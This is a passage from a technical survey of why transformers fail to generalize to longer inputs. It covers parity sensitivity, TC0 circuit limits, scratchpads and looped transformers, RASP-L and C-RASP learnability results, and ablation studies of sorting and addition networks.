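None of the networks they trained learned parity. They tested the log n scaling on the first-bit task and on translation, but not on parity. To see why training misses their solution, they varied the one weight that produces k/n, whose correct value is 1. The network's error rose and fell so rapidly as the weight changed that gradual adjustment would be unlikely to find the right value. If the weight were 1.01, for example, the network would count 10 ones as 10.1, and the marker would still fall mostly at position 10. But it would count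 100 ones as 101 and give the wrong parity. A network with this error would be right on every string with fewer than 50 ones and unreliable beyond that.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that every transformer for parity has this weakness. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, the highest possible value. For majority (whether more than half the bits are 1) it grows like √n, and for the first-bit task it is 1.

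Suppose a transformer computes parity at every length, outputting 1 or −1, and all its weights are shifted by a tiny amount in a random direction. Hahn and Rofin show that on long enough strings, the average squared change in its output is close to 1 or more if the network is wide compared with its depth. For comparison, a network that always output 0 would have a squared error of exactly 1. A smaller shift only delays the failure to longer strings. The correct weights therefore lie at a sharp minimum of the error, which gradual training rarely finds and easily leaves.

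Their experiments support the theory at short lengths. They trained separate networks for each length from 4 to 30 and kept those that fitted the function. For parity, the minima became sharper as the length grew. For majority and the first-bit task, the minima were orders of magnitude less sharp and changed little with length. Transformers can learn parity at one fixed length, but they don't necessarily learn a method that works at other lengths. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work on a shortcut of this kind, in which the small network inside a layer memorizes which counts are odd.

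The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs, so it gives no exact prediction for strings just beyond the training range. It also describes the set of possible weights, not the path training takes through it. It covers only networks without a mask that give a single output.

The sensitivity that makes parity hard for transformers does not explain why they fail to add long numbers. Each digit of a sum depends on the two digits in its column, and it depends on a lower column only when every column in between adds up to 9. A column of random digits has a one in ten chance of adding up to 9, so on average fewer than five input digits can affect a given output digit, however long the numbers are.

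The results on parity can seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Hahn also proved that transformers with hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token, cannot compute parity. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers with a fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per number cannot compute parity for long enough strings. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that one layer is never enough, because a one-layer network's average sensitivity grows only slightly faster than √n, while parity's equals the input length n.

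Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network requires the total length of the string at each position, but early positions don't have this information under a causal mask. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove the requirement with a four-layer softmax-attention construction that works with or without a mask and needs no layer normalization.

| Result | Main assumptions | Can a transformer compute parity at every length? |
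|---|---|---|
| Hahn | Hard attention | No |
| Hahn | Softmax attention, limited magnification | Not ruled out, but confidence must shrink |
| *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* | Fixed depth, fixed number of bits per number | No |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | One layer | No |
| Chiang and Cholak | Two layers, exact arithmetic, string length known | Yes |
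| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | Four layers, exact arithmetic, position values that grow | Yes |
| Hahn and Rofin | Wide network with layer normalization | Yes, but tiny changes to the weights ruin it on long strings |

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A network with six layers need not fail at addition when a carry has to travel much further than six columns. The school method takes one step per column, but a machine that works on all columns at once can find the carries in a fixed number of stages.

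Computer scientists study such machines as circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. The class TC0 contains each function that a family of circuits of a certain kind can compute, with one circuit for each input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) defines the class using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, each with any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and the number of stages between input and output must stay below a fixed bound.

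*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if the number of bits in each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A single pass through such a transformer can therefore compute only functions in TC0.

Parity, addition and sorting all lie inside:

- **Parity.** One gate tests whether the string has at least one 1, another whether it has at least two, and so on up to n. All these gates work at the same time. The next stage adds the first result, subtracts the second, adds the third and continues in the same way. For 01101 the first three tests succeed, and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 means odd.
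- **Addition.** A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to more than 9 and every column in between adds up to exactly 9. A circuit can check all such pairs of columns at once. In 9980 + 29, the tens add up to 10 and the hundreds and thousands to 9 each, so the carry reaches the front without passing through the columns one by one.
- **Sorting.** For each item, a circuit counts how many items are smaller, which gives the item's place in the output. In the list 7 2 9 4, two items are smaller than 7, so 7 comes third. *Parallel algorithms for power circuits and the word problem* (2021) states the general result for sorting a list by keys.

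If a function is in TC0, this particular proof of impossibility does not apply to it. That does not prove that a transformer can compute the function, because the simulation result shows only that TC0 circuits can simulate transformers. Actual networks provide better evidence. Hand-built transformers compute parity at every length, and the networks trained with position coupling added 200-digit numbers with a fixed number of layers. Ordinary trained transformers therefore fail at 6 digits or 41 bits for some reason other than inability in principle.

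Finite precision limits a transformer's ability to compute parity. With a fixed number of bits per number, a transformer falls into AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates and which does not contain parity. Unlike a two-state machine, a single-pass transformer with this precision cannot track parity at every length. The same obstacle does not arise for the carry rule in addition, which needs only "some" and "every", because OR and AND gates can compute both.

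Trained networks fail at parity on strings far shorter than their precision allows. A network needs roughly $\log_2 n$ bits of precision to distinguish k ones from k + 1 in a string of n bits. The 11 significant bits of a common 16-bit format are enough for about 2,000 symbols, and the 24 bits of the 32-bit format are enough for about 16 million. Delétang and colleagues' transformers were near chance on strings a little longer than 40 symbols.

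### Scratchpads and repeated layers

Scratchpads and repeated layers both let the amount of computation grow with the input. With a scratchpad, the network runs once for each token it writes. In the running-parity scratchpad, each entry depends on only two tokens, so its average sensitivity no longer increases with input length. Hahn and Rofin trained a network in this format and found that its minima stayed flat even at lengths around 300.

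The network must still find the two tokens that matter, which was the difficulty for Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models. In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, Duan, Shi and Xu (2023) trained ordinary transformers on numbers of about six digits and found that the attention weights had the right pattern up to the training length. Beyond that length, both the pattern and the accuracy broke down. They then trained networks with attention restricted to a small moving window around the relevant tokens and position numbers that repeat in a cycle. These networks were 100% accurate on sums of 60-digit numbers, and on parity with running partial results up to the same size (about 200 bits).

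A fixed-width attention window prevents dilution because the number of competing tokens is the same at every input length. But the networks were trained with the window, so the result does not show how the ordinary networks would have performed with better-directed attention. The researchers also supplied part of the solution by choosing the window to suit each task.

Turing Programs, a more general scratchpad format that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024, copy the working text at each step with a small change, as a Turing machine alters one square of its tape at a time. In principle this format can express any algorithm. But a transformer may not learn to carry out the steps reliably, and dilution still matters because the text to search through grows with every step.

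A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly and can use more rounds for a harder input, which adds computation without writing out intermediate steps. In an ordinary deeper network, every layer has its own weights. Extra depth of that kind did not help Kuo and colleagues' 60-layer network with longer sums.

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a looped transformer that evaluates Boolean expressions, which combine true (1) and false (0) with "and", "or" and "not". Complexity theorists doubt that TC0 circuits can evaluate such expressions at every depth of nesting, although nobody has proved it, so here a growing number of rounds may be necessary in principle. Each round removes one level of brackets:

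1. The network counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested parts.
2. It treats each of these parts separately and gathers the values at the position of the operator.
3. It looks up the result in a table of eight cases, writes it at that position and blanks out the rest of the part.
4. It stops when no brackets remain.

For ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), the first round evaluates both inner brackets to 1, and the second evaluates (1 and 1) to 1. An expression with d levels of brackets takes exactly d rounds.

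The design avoids both limits. Its attention adds up values without softmax, so nothing is diluted, and the number of rounds rises with the depth. It is also protected against small errors. During training, the weights that count brackets are rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and the weights that direct attention are rounded to 0 or 1, so a weight that should be 1 cannot end up at 1.01. Each round also ends by producing clean symbols.

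Ito and colleagues prove that the network with hand-set weights is exact on expressions of any depth and length. They also trained it from random starting weights on expressions of depth 1 or 2. The Boolean version has 280 trained parameters, and nine of ten seeds converged. The trained networks made no errors on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, the longest of which had 7,441 tokens. Versions for arithmetic modulo 10 and for list operations did equally well. Whether the trained networks remain exact beyond depth 30 depends on how closely their weights match the hand-set ones, and their attention weights often differed.

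The brackets make the task much easier because they mark what to evaluate first. Ito and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their design does not directly handle long addition with carrying. To test whether brackets alone make the task easy, they trained ordinary looped transformers, as introduced by Fan and colleagues in 2024, on the same expressions. These use softmax attention and do not round weights. With learned positions, all five seeds mastered Boolean expressions of depths 1 and 2, but they scored 55% at depth 3 and 48% at depth 10, where guessing gives 50%.

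### Which limits can be raised with the weights unchanged

One can sharpen a trained network's attention by multiplying its scores by log n / log N, which is 1 at the longest training length and grows slowly as inputs get longer. In the example with D = 5 and N = 20, this would raise the right token's weight from 0.60 to 0.96 at n = 100 and from 0.13 to 0.99 at n = 1,000. If accuracy on long inputs recovers, dilution caused the failure. The rescaling works only if the right token already has the highest score, as the experiment on finding the largest item illustrates.

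One can also increase numerical precision by running the same weights in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit. This should make no difference for parity near the end of the training range, since 16 bits are already enough to tell the counts apart.

A standard six-layer transformer has no weights for a seventh layer, so adding one means training it or copying another. A looped network reuses the same layers, so extra rounds take only more time. Ito and colleagues in effect tested whether ordinary looped transformers fail because they have too few rounds, since they gave each network as many rounds as the expression had levels. Accuracy still fell to near chance at depth 3, so a shortage of rounds cannot explain the failure.

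A program can likewise let a model write a longer scratchpad. This helps if the model would otherwise have to stop early, but not if it makes mistakes in its first few steps, as Anil and colleagues' models did on long strings.

When small errors in the weights make a network fail at parity on long strings, the failure does not meet the definition of a resource limit. A network that counts 100 ones as 101 because of such an error would do so with any amount of memory, precision or time. Its method is correct except for a single constant, but that constant is part of the procedure.

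## Which functions transformers learn in a form that works at every length

Hand-built transformers can compute parity at every length, but training has not produced one that does. Trained transformers can sort lists, or copy strings without repeated symbols, at lengths beyond the training range. Whether a transformer can represent a function therefore does not predict whether it will learn a version that works on longer inputs. Work since 2023 suggests that a better predictor is whether a short program of a particular kind computes the function at every length.

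### Programs that run on a transformer

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language for describing computations that a transformer can perform. A program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a program is a fixed list of steps without loops or branches. Some steps change the value at each position separately. In others, which work like attention, each position selects earlier positions by a rule, such as "holds the same token", and combines their values.

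In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues give a program for copying strings without repeated symbols. With its helper function written out, it has three lines:

```
prev  = shift_right(x, 1)       # the token just before each position
place = firsts(prev, x)         # the first position where prev equals the current token
next  = index_select(x, place)  # the token at that position
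```

Suppose the string is a c d b. In the prompt, a > comes before the string, a full stop comes after it, and a second > marks the start of the copy.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | > | a | c | d | b | . | > |
| prev | – | > | a | c | d | b | . |

The last token is `>`. The first position where `prev` is `>` is position 1, which holds `a`, so the program writes `a`. It then runs again on the longer sequence, looks for the first position that follows an `a`, and writes `c`. It continues with `d`, `b` and the full stop, which ends the copy. None of the three lines depends on the length of the string. But given `a a b a`, the same program writes `a` forever, because the first position that follows an `a` also holds an `a`.

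One line of code sorts a list of different numbers by repeatedly outputting the smallest token in the sequence that is larger than the current one. For 7 2 9 4, it outputs 2, 4, 7 and 9.

### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP permits too many operations to predict which programs training finds. For example, a program can halve a position number to locate the middle of the input, but position vectors that support halving in inputs of 20 tokens need not support it in inputs of 50. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L (L for "learnable"). Ordinary values must be small integers. A program can compare two positions or move one step from a position, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions. The same restriction applies to counts, since counting all the tokens so far gives the position. A RASP-L program can therefore count the ones in a string but cannot halve the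 count to see whether it is even.

"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to length-generalize if three conditions hold. First, a single transformer must be able to produce the right next token at every length. Second, a simple RASP-L program must be able to do the same. Third, the training data must rule out every shorter RASP-L program that is right in the training range but wrong outside it.

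The last condition covers programs for functions like Kripke's quus, but only the shorter ones, because the conjecture assumes that training tends not to produce the longer ones. Program length in RASP-L is thus a concrete measure, for transformers, of how natural a function is in Lewis's sense.

One experiment compares this measure of simplicity with polynomial degree. A transformer had to output 1 if all 20 bits of a string were 1, and 0 otherwise. In training the last five bits were always 1, so a function that checks only the first 15 bits fitted the data equally well. When tested on strings whose only 0 was among the last five bits, the transformer was right every time. Checking all the bits takes one line of RASP-L ("search for a 0"), while ignoring the last five would take an extra restriction. Polynomial degree predicts the wrong function, because the lowest-degree polynomial that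 fits the training data ignores the last five bits. The experiment covers only one function at one length, but it shows that simplicity for a transformer can differ from simplicity in ordinary mathematics.

The main experiments used transformers with learned absolute positions, usually with 20 seeds per setting.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | found | trained to length 60, near perfect up to 150 |
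| Finding the most frequent symbol | found | trained to length 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copying without repeats | found | trained to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | found | trained to length 35, strong at 50 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | not found | fails |
| Addition | not found | at chance from 5 tokens past the training range |
| Parity | not found | at chance from 5 tokens past the training range |

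The results match the conjecture, though going from 40 to 50 symbols is a modest extension. The parity result is weaker evidence than it looks, because without a scratchpad the networks could not fit the training data either. Where the researchers report "not found", a short program may still exist that they did not find.

The repairs are better evidence, because Zhou and colleagues changed a task's format to make its program shorter and then observed whether the networks improved. For addition, they used index hints, so the program no longer had to calculate positions, and had the network write the units digit first. The program can then work out the carry from what it has already written. There is a carry if the digits in the previous column add up to more than 9, or if they add up to exactly 9 and the digit written for that column is 0.

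With index hints, networks could add random numbers longer than those in training, whether they wrote the units or the leading digit first. On sums with the longest possible carry chains, only networks that wrote the units first succeeded, and most of their runs were perfect at 50 digits after training on more than 40. Writing the leading digit first requires a much longer program, because that digit can depend on every column. This order still worked after the researchers made long carry chains as common in training as short ones. That result supports the condition on training data, because the change ruled out programs that handle only short chains.

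One scratchpad for parity combined index hints with the running plus and minus signs. All networks trained with it on up to 40 bits were perfect at 50 bits. Another scratchpad, which gave the number of ones modulo 10 before the answer, led to no significant length generalization. A scratchpad therefore helps only if each of its steps has a simple program.

### A guarantee for an idealized learner

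The conjecture is informal, and nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that a task has no program in it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a related theorem about an idealized learner. This is a mathematical procedure and does not involve gradual training. For each n, it works as follows:

1. Take all transformers that accept up to n tokens and compute in the same way wherever the input starts in the window.
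2. Keep those that give the right output on every input of length up to n/2.
3. From these, choose one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of any attention that depends only on position. The last term discourages accidental attention between tokens further apart than any in training.

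The theorem applies to functions that a transformer of bounded complexity could compute at every length using only periodic information about position, such as whether a position is odd or even, and local information, such as which token comes just before. For each such function there is a length $N_0$ such that, for every n above $N_0$, the transformer that the learner fits on inputs up to length n/2 is right on all inputs up to length n.

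The proof depends on the complexity limit, which leaves the learner only finitely many algorithms. Each incorrect algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training range includes all these lengths, only the correct ones remain. The argument shows that $N_0$ exists but does not give its value.

Huang and colleagues identify functions that qualify using C-RASP, a language whose programs count the positions so far that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. A program for balanced brackets, for example, checks that closing brackets don't outnumber opening ones at any point and that the totals are equal. Every function with a C-RASP program that uses only periodic and local positions qualifies for the guarantee.

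Transformers learn to copy strings in a form that works at every length if no symbol repeats, because looking up the next symbol requires only the token just before each position. This doesn't extend to arbitrary strings. When a transformer of the permitted kind reads an input of 2N symbols, all the information the second half needs from the first fits into C log N bits, where C is a constant. When N grows from a thousand to a million, that limit only doubles, while the amount of text to copy grows a thousandfold.

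Adding n-digit numbers in the ordinary format does not qualify either, for the same reason. Subtracting the second number from the sum gives the first number, so computing the sum requires all of the first number's digits.

No C-RASP program computes parity. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will fail to generalize parity to longer inputs, but it does not prove this, because C-RASP might not cover every function that qualifies for the guarantee.

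When a function does not qualify, the complexity of the transformers the learner chooses must grow without limit as the training range grows. For ordinary addition, the learner never converges to a single algorithm. The theorem allows it to succeed sometimes at twice the training length, but it will keep failing if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths.

Transformers trained in the ordinary way on lengths up to 50 and tested at lengths 101 to 150 largely behaved as the theory predicts. The tasks included 17 simple formal languages. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13, proved that the other four have none, and saw length generalization only on the 13. Generalization failed, for example, on the task of deciding whether the last symbol other than e is a b, which a two-state machine can do. All the tasks lie in TC0, the class that contains every function a transformer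 can compute in a single pass, so membership in TC0 does not explain the difference.

The researchers chose their training settings partly by accuracy on lengths up to 100, so the successes depend on more than the training range. This selection also makes the failures more convincing. The theorem assumes that attention scores grow with the logarithm of the length and covers only learned absolute positions and NoPE, so results with other encodings can differ. In Delétang and colleagues' study, the transformer that wrote out binary strings twice at up to 500 symbols was the best of many runs, some of which used encodings the theorem does not cover.

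### Whether a sufficient training length can be computed

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* whether one can work out a sufficient training length from the size of the program to be learned. They assume that the learner has an upper limit on the program's size and perfectly fits data that include every string up to length N. N is then long enough if any two programs within that limit that differ on any string also differ on one of length N or less.

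For C-RASP, no algorithm can compute such an N from the size limit, even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers. The proof relies on the fact that, for any equation to be solved in whole numbers, a C-RASP program can accept exactly the strings that encode a solution. If the equation has no solution, this program is equivalent to one that rejects everything. If N were computable, an algorithm could therefore decide whether any given equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

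The smallest solution to a short equation can be very large. For x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers, the smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049. Yang and colleagues encode the value of x as the number of x's in a string, so a program that accepts only solutions to this equation rejects every string of up to a billion symbols, just as a program that rejects everything does. Kripke's sceptic needs pairs of functions like these, and both have fairly short programs.

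The result covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. If they also round inside attention, we can compute a sufficient length, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. With p bits of precision, a network can test whether a string contains at least $2^p$ a's. With 16 bits, this network gives the same answer as one that always answers no on every string shorter than 65,536 symbols. Transformers of this kind can count only up to a fixed threshold, so they cannot decide at every length whether a string has more a's than b's.

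Yang and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why trained transformers always get worse on long enough inputs. The results may explain failures far beyond the training range, but they do not explain well why addition fails at six digits. They concern the hardest pair of programs of a given size, and a particular task may be learnable from much shorter strings. According to an earlier result by Chen and colleagues (2025), one-layer programs for deciding whether a string has more a's than b's can be learned from strings whose maximum length is only quadratic in the largest constant allowed in the program.

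### Scratchpads with fixed and growing alphabets

With a long enough scratchpad, a transformer can in principle simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee of length generalization covers a much smaller set of problems. If the scratchpad uses a fixed set of tokens and a C-RASP program can produce each next token, the whole computation can decide only problems in TC0.

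Simulating a Turing machine involves copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest of several entries about the same item. Transformers do not reliably extend either operation to longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues solve the copying problem by giving each position in the input its own label, or signpost, as index hints do. Longer inputs need more labels, so the alphabet grows with the input.

The scratchpad solves the second problem by recording changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the scratchpad lists three changes, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0, and from 0 to 1. There are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell now holds 1. The network can work this out by comparing counts, without finding the latest entry. In 2026, Sarrof and colleagues introduced an idealized learner for unlimited alphabets. With labels and recorded changes, this learner can learn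 to simulate any Turing machine at all sufficiently large lengths. The scratchpad's length is proportional to the machine's running time and the length of the input.

A transformer can compute parity without labels in the format that Kraus and colleagues designed. It writes "even, odd, even, odd" and so on until it has written one more word than the string has ones, and the last word is the answer. For 1101, which has three ones, it stops after the fourth word, "odd". It only has to compare the number of words it has written with the number of ones, so it doesn't have to find the bit that belongs to the current step, which Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models had difficulty doing.

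Networks trained with this format on lengths up to 30 still worked at 60, while those with a standard scratchpad failed. On a task that tracks the order of five objects through swaps and other rearrangements, labels alone extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes improved accuracy further. These figures come from the three best seeds, which the researchers selected partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so they show that training can produce these results but not how often it does.

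Kraus and colleagues trained the spare labels by starting the numbering at a random point. The number of trained labels therefore still limits input length, as it does with the Abacus embeddings for addition.

### A few long strings against many short ones

Real training sets contain only a small sample of the possible strings. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) calculate how success on longer strings depends on both the number and the length of the training strings. They assume fixed precision throughout and, in the main result, no positional encodings. One of their idealized learners draws weights at random until it finds a network that fits all the training data.

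Their bounds include a threshold length C, which depends on the sizes of the target network and the learned network. If the training strings are shorter than C, no number of examples gives a guarantee. At length C, the number of examples required is on the order of $s^C$, where s is the alphabet size. Making the strings s times as long reduces that number by a factor of at least $s^C/2$. Further increases in length help less and less.

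One of their test tasks, deciding whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet, shows why length matters so much. No string of 14 letters can contain all 15. A random string of 15 letters contains all 15 about once in 335,000 cases, so a training set of 100,000 such strings would probably have no positive example. About 60% of random 50-letter strings contain the whole alphabet.

In experiments with ordinary training, training on longer strings often gave better results than training on more short ones with the same total number of tokens. The tests used strings five times as long as those in training. Henry and colleagues kept only networks that fitted their training data perfectly, so the results do not show how often training reaches that point. They also note that their formulas predict how the requirements grow but do not yet give realistic numbers for a particular network.

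Long carry chains are the informative cases for addition, and Zhou and colleagues made them common without lengthening the sums.

### From a learnable task to one trained network

The theorems describe what an idealized learner will find, given a task and a set of training strings, so they do not distinguish between networks trained on the same data. Yet the ten networks that Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained on identical sums performed very differently on longer ones. Whether any one of these networks contains a procedure that works at every length depends on its weights.

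The theory still helps us judge how likely it is that a network has learned such a procedure. If a task has a short C-RASP program and a network remains accurate well beyond its training range, the network has probably learned a length-uniform procedure or something close to one. A network trained on ordinary sums with learned absolute positions is less likely to have learned one, because the idealized learner needs an ever more complex transformer for that task as the range grows. If such a network is perfect up to N digits, it probably relies on something specific to that range.

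For addition, this conclusion applies to the whole task but not necessarily to every part. A RASP-L program with index hints applies the same rule for adding a column at every length, so that rule is not what prevents length generalization. A network that fails on longer sums, as the theory predicts, might therefore use the same rule for every column but read the wrong digits.

Zhou and colleagues found a split of this kind in networks trained to count from one number to another. They gave each network a start and an end number, followed by random numbers instead of the correct sequence. A network that follows the counting program should still add 1 to the latest number, and the networks nearly always did, both within and beyond the training range. They were less reliable at stopping. Some ended the sequence too early, and those trained on short sequences often failed to stop at the end number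 when the sequence was long. Their errors on long counts therefore seem to come from the stopping rule, not the rule for adding 1. This evidence comes entirely from outputs, and the researchers do not claim that the trained weights resemble those of a transformer translated directly from the RASP-L program.

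## What trained models compute inside the training range

Errors on long inputs are only indirect evidence about the procedure in a network's weights, but researchers can also examine the network itself. One common method is ablation, or removing part of a trained model to see whether its outputs depend on that part. Such studies have found networks that score the same inside the training range but compute their answers differently. Some of these networks also give wrong answers on particular short inputs.

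### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Gatmiry and colleagues trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different integers. Each network had two layers, one attention head per layer and no positional encoding. The networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They soon sorted every list correctly, and training continued for 60,000 batches of 4,096 lists, or about 246 million lists.

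The researchers then removed the attention in the second layer. Some networks still sorted every list, while others sorted almost none, and hardly any fell in between. (Removing the attention in the first layer broke all of them.) The paper calls the networks that still sorted single-stage and those that failed two-stage. Although the two kinds were equally accurate on random lists of 16, only the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect on longer lists.

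The scale of the starting weights largely determines whether a network becomes two-stage. When both layers started at the same scale, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All 100 did when the second layer started at a scale 30% larger, and none did when the first layer started at a scale 20% larger. So neither the task nor the training data determined which procedure these networks learned.

The difference between the two kinds depends on the gap, at each step, between the number the network has just written and the one that should follow. For integers between 1 and 256, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 2 in a list of 128. In a list of all 256 integers, every gap is 1.

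In a single-stage network, attention gives the most weight to the correct next number and some weight to slightly larger ones. At the training length, between three and four numbers each get more than 4% of the weight. Gatmiry and colleagues think the later parts of the network pick the right number out of this blend. In lists eight times as long, nearly nine numbers each get more than 4%, and they are much closer together in value.

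In most two-stage networks, the first layer can handle a gap of 1 by itself, since removing the second attention does no harm there. The second attention handles larger gaps. Forcing it onto a wrong number almost always changed the output to that number, whatever the gap. Forcing the first attention onto a wrong number, while leaving its input to the second unchanged, had almost no effect once the gap reached 20.

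At medium gaps, the first attention also seems to set a rough upper bound on the second one's search. When the researchers forced the first attention onto a larger number, the second usually settled on a value between the current number and that larger one. With this narrower search, the second attention picked the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

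### An error already present in short lists

Single-stage networks also fail on short lists of consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116 in shuffled order. Two-stage networks sort these lists correctly. The failure is not due to length, because the lists are as long as those in training and contain only numbers that appeared there.

Random tests would almost never reveal this error, because long runs of consecutive integers are extremely rare in random lists. A random list of 16 integers between 1 and 256 contains on average about one pair that differ by 1, but a run of eight or more would have occurred in only about two of the 246 million training lists. About one random list in $4 \times 10^{22}$ consists entirely of consecutive integers.

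Longer lists inevitably contain values that are close together. In a random list of 128 integers from the same range, half of all neighbouring values differ by 1 when sorted. The length test exposed an error that the network already made on lists of 16, but which random lists of that length almost never triggered.

This undermines the length argument's second premise, that the model is right up to N and wrong beyond it. A single-stage network is not always right up to N, so even on the finite-range reading it does not compute sorting for lists of 16. The calculator reply does not explain these errors, since a jumbled list of 16 consecutive integers needs no more positions, layers or output tokens than any other list of 16.

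Training on longer lists removes this error but makes another one worse. Networks trained on lists of 64, including single-stage ones, sort a fully consecutive list perfectly, whereas single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 get only 89% of the steps right. But when the researchers left a large empty interval in the middle of a list, every network handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly on larger ones. That limit shrank as the training lists grew longer, because large gaps became rare in training.

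The two-stage networks also make this second error, although they usually handle larger gaps than single-stage networks. A network can therefore pass the length test and still get some lists of the training length wrong. The length test is unlikely to reveal such errors, because large gaps become rarer as lists get longer.

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, using lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time with repeats allowed. Again some networks used the second attention and some did not, but in a reversal of the earlier pattern, the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

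Two-stage networks do badly when many values lie close to the minimum. This weakness matters more in longer lists because the average gap between the two smallest values shrinks, from about 240 in a random list of 16 to about 32 in a list of 128. Single-stage networks handle closely spaced values better but repeated values worse, because many copies of the second-smallest number can together draw more attention than the minimum, much as in softmax dilution. The researchers suggest that a second layer helps with this problem, though they have not analysed these networks in as much depth as the sorting networks.

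Whether a network generalizes to longer lists therefore depends on which inputs it gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common as lists get longer. Neither simpler nor more complex procedures always generalize better.

### Two-digit sums in a wider layout

A network trained to sort can fail on lists of the training length, but some procedures give the right answer on every training input and fail only on other inputs. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) describes an example in a network that has one layer with four attention heads and learned position vectors. The network trains on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056.

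These sums already contain all 200 cases of column addition, so if the network fails on larger numbers, the reason cannot be that a case was missing from its training data.

The network got 92.0% of the two-digit sums right, averaged over five seeds. When Shintani padded the same sums with zeros, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The padding lengthened the text from 10 positions to 13, so parts of it fell on positions that training had never covered, and the digits shifted from their positions in training. The network's 92% accuracy on its own training sums is also below the near-perfect score that a length test requires, but the drop to almost zero is still clear.

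Shintani tried simplified versions of three encodings that mark the columns. In the wider layout, two of them raised the share of individual characters that the network predicted correctly and the third lowered it, but the network never got more than 0.02% of full answers right with any of them. Only training on both layouts helped, raising the share of full answers it got right in the wider layout to 44.3%, though accuracy in the original layout fell to 58.9%.

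A second problem appeared with genuine three-digit numbers. In a sum of two numbers below 100, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore use the hundreds place only to record this carry, without making a mistake in training. For 241 + 320, this rule gives 0, but the correct hundreds digit is 5. Networks trained on both layouts strongly favored the rule's digit over the correct one and got at most 0.7% of three-digit sums right.

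Shintani then added training examples aimed at this error, after which the networks ranked the correct digit above the incorrect one. Repeating an equal amount of old data had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the content of the new examples and not from the additional training. The first digits improved much more than whole answers. On sums without a carry into the hundreds, the first two of the four answer digits were both right 69% of the time, up from almost never, but only about 3% of answers were entirely correct.

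Later rounds dealt with the remaining digits. The table gives exact-match accuracy on three-digit sums, in percent. The first four rows come from the one-layer network and the last three from a larger, two-layer network.

| Training data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layouts | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| With examples against the flag | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
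| Carry-repaired network, control data | 31.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Carry-repaired network, last digits taught together with correct first digits | 54.1 | 70.0 | 58.5 |
| Larger network, same method | 73.3 | 75.3 | 71.6 |
| Larger network, later control | 70.6 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Larger network, with examples against tens errors | 79.7 | 85.5 | 82.2 |

Teaching the network the last digits alone helped less than teaching them in the context of correct first digits. Shintani concludes that the network often had the right first digits but attached the wrong ending. After this training, most of the larger network's remaining errors involved only the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it produced one. The last round of examples reduced both errors.

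The first two stages are the most informative about the original network. Each later stage starts from a network that earlier repairs have already changed, so the tens error, for example, is a fact about the repaired network. Shintani supports the carry-flag account with outputs, scores and attention patterns, not with a full analysis of the weights.

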